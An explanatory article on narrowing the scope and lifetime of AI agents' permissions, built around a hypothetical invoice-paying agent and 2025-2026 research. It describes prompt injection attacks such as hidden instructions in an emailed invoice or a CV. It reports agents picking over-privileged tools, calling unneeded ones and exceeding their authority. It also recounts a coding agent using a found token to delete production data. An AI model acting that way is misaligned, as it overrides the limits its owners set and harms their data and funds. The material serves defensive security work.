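# Limiting the scope and duration of standing permissions for AI agents

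## What a standing permission is and why AI agents are given them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, repair code and pay bills. To do this work, an agent needs permission to act on someone's systems and data, and people often give that permission once, broadly and with no end date. A standing permission is one that stays usable between tasks, even when no task needs it. Computer security researchers began studying how far permissions should reach and how long they should last in the 1970s. Courts have faced similar questions for much longer, in disputes over search powers and delegated authority.

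*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model together with tools, credentials and an objective. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, key or token. A tool is an operation that the model can request by name, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The model only produces text, so surrounding software detects the request, makes the call and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats each call as the moment at which permission matters, including calls that only read, because reading private data needs authority as much as changing it does.

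### The parts of a grant

A grant is one act of giving permission. A complete grant names the grantor who gives the permission, the holder who receives it, the action the holder may take, and the resource on which the holder may take it. It also sets a duration and any conditions. The actions, resources and amounts make up the scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive operation or of an extension to the grant. It also points out that an agent can have a tool available without having permission to call it.

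A hypothetical firm uses an agent to pay about 40 supplier invoices a month, in five-minute runs, from an account holding $300,000. The agent only needs to read one mailbox, look up suppliers and send payments. Whoever set it up was in a hurry and gave it full access to the mailbox and a payment key with no cap or end date.

| Part of the grant | Mailbox | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The firm | The firm |
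| Holder | The agent | The agent, or anyone else who gets hold of the key |
| Action | Read, send, delete | Send payments of any size to anyone |
| Resource | Every message | The account holding $300,000 |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Duration | No end date | No end date |

The mailbox grant is too wide because the agent needs to read messages but not send or delete them. The payment grant is also too wide. If each invoice gets its own run, the agent works for 200 minutes a month, but the key is live for all 43,200 minutes of a 30-day month, which is 216 times as long.

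A permission can be too broad or last too long, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A key with no spending cap can be used to empty an account even if it expires after five minutes. A key with a low cap and no end date limits each loss, but a thief can keep using it until somebody notices.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Grants are usually judged by the principle of least privilege, which requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original page to a university computer security class four decades later. The tutorial's main argument is that a small set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. It also narrows any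 later inquiry. If money leaves the firm's account, investigators must examine every program able to move it, so they have less to examine when few programs have that privilege.

The rule ties privileges to a job, so on a strict reading the invoice agent has none between runs. Security engineers call this zero standing privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend "fail-safe defaults", which means starting from no access and requiring a reason for each permission. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule meant to allow access tends to block it, so somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule meant to block access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use. If the firm had forgotten to let the agent read the mailbox, the first run would have failed and someone would have fixed it that day. Instead, the firm gave the agent permission to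 delete mail, and because every run succeeds, nobody has a reason to review that permission.

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but it does not determine on whose behalf the program acts. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short memoir, illustrates this gap with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory named SYSX, which also held the billing records. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX and debugging output to any file the user named. To let it update the statistics, Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held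 the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds problems with the obvious fixes. If the compiler refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file by name, other sensitive files would stay exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody later added the licence. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, because the compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing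 records would not have a capability for them.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. The firm gives it power over the account, but anyone can send the emails that set it to work.

### How dormant permissions come into use

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Databases can reliably prevent a similar attack, SQL injection, by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that the problem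 will ever be fully solved, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

For the invoice agent, the worst case is a message disguised as a supplier's bill, with hidden instructions to send $300,000 to a new account. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. Excess mailbox access adds to the danger, since the agent could forward private correspondence or delete the message that misled it. Parkinson and colleagues stress that this sort of danger comes from combining kinds of access. Access to private data, untrusted content or a channel to the outside may be acceptable alone, but an agent that has all three can leak the data on a stranger's instructions.

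Excess permissions can also be used when no attacker is involved. People leave most of their excess permissions unused, and Parkinson and colleagues cite this as a reason the excess persists, because nothing draws attention to it. Agents explore more than people do. Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data access controls, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents can do a job in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

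Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used 544 simulated tasks to test how often agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it alone. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's line manager. The ordinary tools went through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while a powerful one wrote directly to the employee database. The researchers made ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Six of eleven models then used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all three ordinary ones. Repeated errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first 5 times, after trying one ordinary tool 13 times, and after trying two 35 times.

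Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found rates of over-privileged tool selection from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B. Qwen's rate was only 6.1% when no tool failed, so errors account for most of the behaviour. These percentages do not transfer well between set-ups (Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun), and newer models have since overtaken those that both teams used. However, the headline measure is lenient because it does not count calls to a powerful tool after the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a simple retry would have worked. Including those cases raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18.0% to 87.3%.

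For the invoice agent, the trigger could be as ordinary as a supplier lookup that times out. An agent with access to the whole mailbox may then search unrelated correspondence for bank details and pay whatever account it finds.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's hosting provider Railway, explains that the agent found a Railway token stored locally and used it to delete a storage volume, and that Railway's interface carried out the request as it would any other authenticated command. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete production data. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been limited to domains. The deletion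 took nine seconds, and the latest available backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests of this kind.

### Why grantors still choose standing permissions

Standing permissions are appealing largely because they let agents work while nobody is watching. If the invoice agent starts at two in the morning and needs a person to release its permission, the suppliers wait until somebody wakes up. A key with no end date also avoids the stoppages that happen when a credential expires unnoticed. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey by the password-management company 1Password in which 38% of respondents said their companies had suffered outages or delays from credential problems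 such as expiry or revocation.

Standing permissions also reduce interruptions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 papers and open-source systems along with five commercial agents, finds that keeping the burden on users low is a recurring aim, and that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests. People who approve almost every request will soon want the agent to stop asking, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the prompts they saw.

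The strongest reason for standing permissions is that a grantor often cannot know what a task will require. Zhou and Zhang write that the plan is often incomplete when a task is delegated, since an agent may discover which resource it needs only after looking at earlier results. The elastic-privilege paper by Parkinson and colleagues gives the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, the code-hosting service. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. An older type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository its user can reach. A narrow read-only token would be safer for that task, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository. The broad token lets the user set up access once for all of these requests.

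Organisations also grant standing permissions out of habit. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. They then applied the same practice to software, where the paper considers this reason much weaker. Once a credential has been issued, few people manage how long it lasts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information and access from one session to the next, describes tokens that remain valid after the consent behind them has ended, and finds that researchers mostly treat credentials as a matter of configuration. Permission that remains usable after its justification has ended is residual authority, and a standing permission produces it by default.

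### How common they are

The most direct figures come from the 1Password survey, which ran online from May 26 to June 3, 2026. It covered 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Among the developers, 40% said they give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task is complete. Among developers who use agents, 33% reported that their company had suffered a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities, compared with 27% of all respondents. The survey also found that 47% of developers said one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content.

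The 33% figure covers "non-human identities", a category that includes service accounts and programming keys, which companies used long before they had agents, so it does not measure how many incidents agents caused. Atwell also does not compare firms that leave access in place with firms that remove it. 1Password sells access products, so it had a commercial interest in finding that the problem is large. SecurityBrief New Zealand cites the 40% figure in an article about one of those products, which removes a persistent account once the task is over.

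Other evidence supports this, though it also has weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, calls over-privileged access widespread in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Its survey, which also relies on self-reporting, found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% were over-privileged. The workflows are scripts and mostly involve no language model, but the result does not rely on self-reporting.

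The 1Password respondents disagreed about who should answer for what an agent does with its access, and 65% thought responsibility at their company fell on the wrong person. Jason Meller, a 1Password vice president, said in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that responsibility belongs with whoever authorised the access, regardless of who typed the prompts.

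## Deciding what the agent may do

Whoever authorises an agent's access has to decide its scope. A workable approach is to list everything the agent can already do, compare that with what it has used, and then narrow its permissions. This means choosing which tools, operations and resources the agent may use, which values each call may contain, what data comes back, and whether the agent may pass a permission on.

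### Comparing reach with use

An inventory has to record what each credential can do, which may differ from what its owner intended. PocketOS intended its Railway token for managing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production data. The inventory also has to cover credentials in any file the agent can open. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause a system to do, directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. They warn that credentials buried inside tools can give an agent more authority than anyone knowingly issued.

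The invoice agent's inventory lists full access to the mailbox and an uncapped payment key. Suppose six months of logs show that the agent reads supplier emails, looks up suppliers and sends payments, but never sends or deletes mail. The firm can immediately remove its permissions to send and delete mail.

Comparisons like this usually show a large surplus of permissions. The paper on elastic least privilege quotes two figures. The first is that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. It comes from Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permission risks, cited through a company blog post by Joy Chik. The post also announced new Microsoft identity products, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The second is the 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows mentioned earlier, from a study that Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security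 Symposium in 2022. It counts workflows with any excess permissions and doesn't show how much excess each one had. Neither study was about AI agents, but agents reach data through the same accounts and access controls, so they can inherit excess permissions.

Usage logs help show what an agent needs, but they can understate or overstate it. A permission that the agent needs once a year will look unused in a six-month log. An agent may also use a permission regularly without needing it. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operations assistant with 47 tools that had to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With full access, it searched the logs through a command-line terminal in 31% of runs, so a frequency count would mark the terminal as necessary. When the researchers removed the terminal, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud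 storage and succeeded about as often as before. Removing the cloud reading tool cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. If the grantor has a test environment, removing a permission and rerunning the task gives better evidence than a log.

### Narrowing the grant

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to apply at several levels. Limiting which tools the model can see is not enough, because a permitted tool can still do harm when called with the wrong recipient or amount. Common software for building agents often stops there. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit and found that all three control which tools an agent has by default. It criticises agent frameworks for exposing tools without authorising each call.

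The table applies each level to the invoice agent.

| Level | Current grant | Narrower grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Full mailbox access and a payment key | A mail reader, supplier lookup and payments |
| Operations | Read, send and delete mail; send payments | Read mail; look up suppliers; send payments |
| Resources | Every message; the whole account | The invoice folder; the same account, within caps |
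| Arguments | Any payee and any amount | Approved suppliers; up to $2,000 a payment and $30,000 a month |
| Data returned | Whole messages | Supplier, invoice number, amount and due date |
| Delegation | No restriction | None |

Supplier lookup must be read-only. If the agent could edit a supplier's bank details, a hidden instruction could lead it to change the account number and then make a payment that passes every other check. The firm also has to decide where the list of approved payees comes from. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes keeping a risky tool locked until facts such as the recipient have been confirmed, and accepting that confirmation only from verified records or an explicit action by the user. The text of an email requesting payment to a new account therefore cannot approve that account.

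The limit on returned data protects the rest of the mailbox. If ordinary software extracts four fields from each invoice, the model never receives the private correspondence that an attacker might ask it to forward. The agent doesn't need to delegate, so the firm can withhold that right. If the firm later adds a second agent to read the mail, that agent should get permission to read invoices but no access to payments.

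The caps can be based on past payments. Suppose the largest routine invoice in the past year was $1,850 and the busiest month came to $27,400. Caps of $2,000 per invoice and $30,000 per month cover both with a little room to spare, and a person can handle anything larger.

Under the original grant, one fraudulent payment could take the full $300,000. The caps limit a single payment to $2,000, less than 1% of the balance, and a month of undetected fraud to $30,000, or 10%. Without the monthly cap, an attacker could empty the account in 150 payments of $2,000, perhaps within minutes. The per-payment cap keeps the attacker from taking the month's $30,000 in a single payment, before anyone has a chance to notice.

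If the monthly cap resets on the first of the month, an attacker could take $30,000 on the last day and another $30,000 the next morning. A rolling 30-day limit prevents this. Even then, the cap only limits how fast money can leave. An unnoticed attacker could still take the whole $300,000 in ten months.

Sometimes there is no single narrowest grant. The agent might be able to check a supplier through either the accounting system or the company directory, and each would expose data that the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that the scales people use to rank permissions often don't distinguish between such options. Microsoft's scale, for example, puts a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) on the same level as one that reaches 11. The grantor therefore has to look at what each option exposes as well as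 its level on the scale.

### Systems that derive or enforce a narrow scope

A person can work through these levels by hand for one agent with one job, but doing so is much harder when an agent's tasks change daily. Researchers have built several systems to automate part of the work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker has a list of rules, each specifying a tool and the values its arguments may take, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, then checks whether each change would widen the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect at once, but changes that widen them need approval.

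In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first set of rules only lets the agent search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the language model proposes adding the tools for that, and the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the rules narrow automatically so that it can message only that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The language model might follow it and propose adding the email-sending tool, but that would widen the rules, so it would also need approval.

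Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with hidden attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. These tests were deliberately unfavourable, because the system approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers think people would also struggle to tell them apart.

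MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives permission hierarchies automatically, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) credits both Progent and MiniScope with a real guarantee when the agent calls a tool, but points out that a call can satisfy every rule even when the evidence behind it is out of date. If a supplier cancels an invoice an hour after the agent reads it, the payment still goes to an approved supplier and falls under the cap.

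*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also criticises caps, because they allow more than the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to pay $100, a $500 limit would still let the agent pay $499. The paper's system, PAuth, tries to authorise exactly what the user requested. The user submits a task in ordinary language, and each service involved uses a language model to translate it into code. Fixed software then turns that code into a description of the calls the service should expect. For the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase would expect one transfer to Citi for the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, prompts a question to the user.

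The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It also let all 100 tasks through without interrupting the user, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 29 tasks triggered a question because they left out a detail or relied on instructions stored elsewhere. "Pay the invoices that arrive this week" is that kind of instruction, so the invoice agent would probably interrupt the firm often unless the amounts came from a trusted source such as the firm's purchase orders. PAuth also requires every service to adopt it and run a language model, although the model cost only 0.2 to 3.8 cents a task on average.

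PRISM, the system that Luo and colleagues built, decides which tools an agent should have before a session begins. It measures how necessary a tool is by running a task with and without it:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

In the deployment-log example, the necessity of the cloud reading tool was 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88, while the terminal's was close to zero. Testing every combination of 47 tools would take too many runs, so PRISM runs a limited number of tests and trains a model to predict the other results. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools, and searches for sets that would leave an attacker with little to use. When a new task arrives, a classifier assigns it a role based on its description. If the classifier's confidence is low, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about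 the others.

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks. With PRISM, agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers measured possible damage by counting the high-risk tools an attacker could reach after taking over the agent at the point most useful to the attacker. PRISM reduced that number to 15.9% of the total. In 486 simulated prompt-injection attacks, agents carried out at least one high-risk action 6.1% of the time, down from 58.2% with full access.

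The 15.9% figure counts tools and doesn't measure losses. PRISM would presumably let the invoice agent keep its payment tool, since the job requires one, and without a spending cap that tool could still empty the account. The tests also used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated environments, where tools return a narrower range of results than they do in practice.

The PRISM experiments included Progent as a comparison. It achieved 76.3% task success, and agents carried out a high-risk action in 20.5% of the attacks. The figure in Progent's own tests was 1.0%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's rules by hand for each type of task, used different models and counted any high-risk action, even if the attacker's goal wasn't achieved. Still, the gap suggests that the protection depends heavily on who writes the rules and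 how well they fit the task.

### Whether models can choose their own limits

Leading models often misjudge which permissions a task needs, although letting the agent decide would be simpler. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. Before each task, a model had to list the files that an agent should be able to read, change or run. The models often left out required files and included unneeded sensitive files in the same list. Telling a model to be more cautious or more generous would therefore fix one kind of error and worsen the other. Giving the models more time to reason mostly made each one more consistent in its own type of mistake.

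Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might touch, then reviewed each entry and removed those it couldn't justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents call more tools than they need when nothing restricts them. Seven models received requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available in each area. The study compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would answer the request. An agent asked for an account balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. All seven models called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The wording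 of the request made the biggest difference. Models stayed close to the minimum when requests were precise, but vague versions of the same requests produced a 2.7-fold excess. The benchmark is based on a very literal reading of each request, so some of the extra calls might have been welcome, but human reviewers judged 71.2% of a sample unwanted and only 11.8% wanted.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between failing to call a necessary tool and calling an unnecessary one. If the first error is r times as bad as the second, the best policy is to call any tool whose chance of being necessary exceeds 1/(1 + r). If r is 4, a model following this policy would call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being necessary, even if the tool is probably unnecessary. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim to have found such a calculation inside the models.

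They also tried several instructions. Listing exactly the right tools kept the models close to the minimum and preserved 95% of the necessary calls, but someone had to know in advance which tools were needed. When the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. This is a reason to leave out any tool that the invoice agent could use but doesn't need.

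Asking the model to justify each planned call increased unnecessary access to private data by 9%, apparently because the model treated its explanation as permission. Asking it to justify the calls and then remove the unsupported ones reduced unnecessary access by 43%, but it also made fewer of the necessary calls (89%, down from 94%).

The 544-task study by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, also tested remedies, including an instruction to prefer less powerful tools and to retry before moving to stronger ones. The instruction helped, but less so once the ordinary tools had failed.

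Training worked better. Models were first trained on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. General safety training was less reliable. One method, which taught models to refuse harmful requests but not to choose the least powerful tool for legitimate ones, lowered the rate for one model from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%.

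Training for the specific problem may help more. According to *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Tu and Tu, training cut a small model's excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. The relative improvement is large, but the starting rate was much lower than in the work of Yang and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

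Newer models still have this problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, FORTIS, that found substantial over-privilege among ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, built from 44 real cases, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, and less often when they asked the user first. In *DelegationBench*'s own tests, however, models asked less often than their judgments suggested they should.

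Even the trained models made errors, so it makes sense to have a model draft the scope and separate software enforce it. The invoice agent can request access to another folder, but it shouldn't be able to grant itself that access.

### When a narrow scope blocks useful work

Narrow permissions can stop agents from doing their jobs, but how often they do depends a good deal on how the grantor chooses them. In Luo and colleagues' tests, disabling tools that an automated check had identified as risky cut task success from 79.4% to 70.9%. Two methods that built roles from past usage cut it to 64.2% and 67.8%, because they dropped tools that agents rarely used but sometimes needed. PRISM granted fewer tools than any of these and lowered task success by only 1.2 percentage points.

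Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to judge such systems, and recommend reporting wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. Evaluations should also establish why a restricted agent failed. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under strict security policies and first checks whether each task is still possible, by rerunning a known solution under the strictest policy or trying to write a new one that complies. Without that check, an agent could be blamed for failing a task that the policy made impossible. The study also found that agents whose actions were blocked tended to run out of time or produce a wrong solution, and seldom stopped early. A refusal should therefore alert a person as well as the agent. Otherwise, the firm may not learn that an invoice is unpaid until the supplier complains.

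Letting the scope widen on request reduces the harm from a wrongful denial but causes some interruptions. In Progent's tests, 6% of rule changes needed approval. PRISM requested more permissions in 6.8% of sessions, and PAuth prompted the user about 29% of tasks with their original wording. These rates measure different things but give a rough idea of the burden. If the invoice agent needed help in 6.8% of its 40 monthly runs, the firm would get about three requests a month, compared with about twelve at 29%. More requests increase the risk of the near-automatic approval described earlier.

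Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, is meant to make agents more selective about the permissions they request. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and may ask for more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Separate software issues the extra permissions for a limited time and deducts from a gradually refilling budget for each minute the agent holds them. The agent can see the deduction rates when it plans its work, and can return a permission early to save its budget for later tasks.

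The price depends on the power of the permission and on what else the agent has had access to. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The software adds up the weights of the extra permissions and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the agent's progress towards a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with one of the three has φ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. The software always refuses the third. The price also rises with repeated requests, so it becomes high during a sudden burst.

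Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to fix a broken build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write permission for another six minutes at a combined 14 units a minute, using 93 units in total. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have used 240. In a second example, the agent encounters a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories but does not have enough units left for a ninth, and the software blocks it from publishing anything because that would complete the forbidden combination.

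These numbers come from a simulation with settings that the researchers chose for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that models would respond to the prices. The budget also limits how long an agent holds a permission, so it offers little protection against damage that takes seconds. For irreversible actions, the researchers recommend either banning them or requiring approval for each use.

The ban would apply to the invoice agent because it combines all three elements in a single session. It reads emails from strangers, has access to private correspondence and sends payments. Parkinson and colleagues accept that rules like this can block legitimate work, and suggest either having the owner approve each exception or passing only cleaned-up information to a separate session. The firm could use one session to read the mail and extract the supplier number, invoice number and amount. Ordinary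 software would check those fields against the firm's own records, and a second session that never sees the emails would make the payment. An invoice for $2,400 would go to an employee, who could pay it without raising the agent's cap.

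## Deciding when the permission ends

Caps limit how much the invoice agent can spend but not when, so its payment key still works on days with no invoices. To prevent this, the firm has to make the permission valid only while the agent has invoices to pay.

The table shows how long the payment permission for the agent's 40 five-minute runs would stay live in a 30-day month under different rules for ending it. The figures hold if payment takes up the last minute of each run and the firm is open eight hours a day for 22 days.

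| When the payment permission ends | Minutes live per month | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| On a date after the month is over | 43,200 | 100% |
| At the close of each working day | 10,560 | 24.4% |
| One hour after each run starts | 2,400 | 5.6% |
| Ten minutes after each run starts | 400 | 0.9% |
| When each run finishes | 200 | 0.5% |
| When each payment step finishes | 40 | 0.1% |

A short token lifetime removes most of the danger from theft, because a thief who copies a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it. It does very little against prompt injection, since the hidden instruction arrives with the emailed invoice that starts the run, just before the agent needs to use the token to pay.

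### Dates and sessions

A fixed expiry date is the easiest way to end a permission. The service checks the date against its clock, so nobody has to notice that the work is over. Expiry also disables copies of a credential that the owner doesn't know about. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes credentials that malware had collected from 6,943 machines. Each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and the owner would have had to find them all to delete it.

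Without an end date, a leaked credential can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked into public code in 2022 and had worked at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% in January 2026. Among those found in 2025, 77% still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials and benefits from alarming numbers, but its test directly checks whether a credential works.

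Some issuers now impose end dates on everyone. In October 2025 GitHub, which owns the JavaScript package registry npm, set a maximum lifetime of 90 days and a default of seven for new tokens that can publish packages. That December it cancelled npm's older tokens, which had no end date. The maximum lifetime of web certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the right site, is also shrinking. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members issue certificates or make browsers, voted in April 2025 to lower it from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A site that renewed once a year under the 398-day limit will have to renew about eight times a year under the 47-day limit, which is practical only if software handles the renewals.

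A 90-day token would still leave the invoice agent's payment permission active between runs. The expiry date only limits how long the permission lasts if the firm forgets to revoke it.

Sessions are shorter and usually end when the user logs out or has been inactive for a while, which suits work that a person is watching. Inactivity is a poor signal for agents, though. If the invoice agent checks the mailbox every minute, it is never inactive, so its session never ends.

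### The end of the task and other events

Ending the permission when the task ends is a closer fit. GitHub does this for automated workflows, giving each job a token that stops working when the job finishes.

Ending a permission when a task ends requires a reliable sign that the task is over. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents to operating systems, found that Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list, but left the process running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. A permission that lasted until the process exited would have continued after the stop command. If a permission instead lasted until the agent reported that it had finished, a manipulated agent could extend it by delaying the report.

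The firm can avoid both problems by ending the payment permission when the payment service confirms the transfer, or after ten minutes if no confirmation arrives.

Other events should also end a permission, such as the departure of the employee who set up the agent or the firm's decision to replace the model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to secure hardware, lists triggers that include action by an administrator, the cancellation of a login session, a failed repeat check of the agent's key and a break in the record of its actions. Under the proposal, any permission the agent passes on must end no later than the agent's own.

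Ending a permission on an event ties it to the reason it was granted, while a date can only estimate when that reason will end. However, someone has to make sure the credential is revoked when the event happens. If the personnel department never tells whoever runs the payment system that an employee has left, the permission stays live. An expiry date is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anyone passing on the news.

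### The end of a step

Even a permission that ends with the task can last longer than the agent needs it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, developed a way to measure this excess. At each step they count the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, then add up the counts:

exposure = Σ |A_t \ P_t|

Here A_t is the set of permissions available to the agent just before step t, P_t is the set that the step requires, and the term in bars is the number of permissions in A_t but not in P_t. One unit of exposure is one unneeded permission available for one step.

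The paper illustrates the measure with an agent that reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, using one permission for each. The invoice agent follows the same pattern when it reads mail, looks up a supplier and pays.

| Arrangement | Excess at step 1 | Excess at step 2 | Excess at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three permissions throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each permission from first use onwards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
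| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

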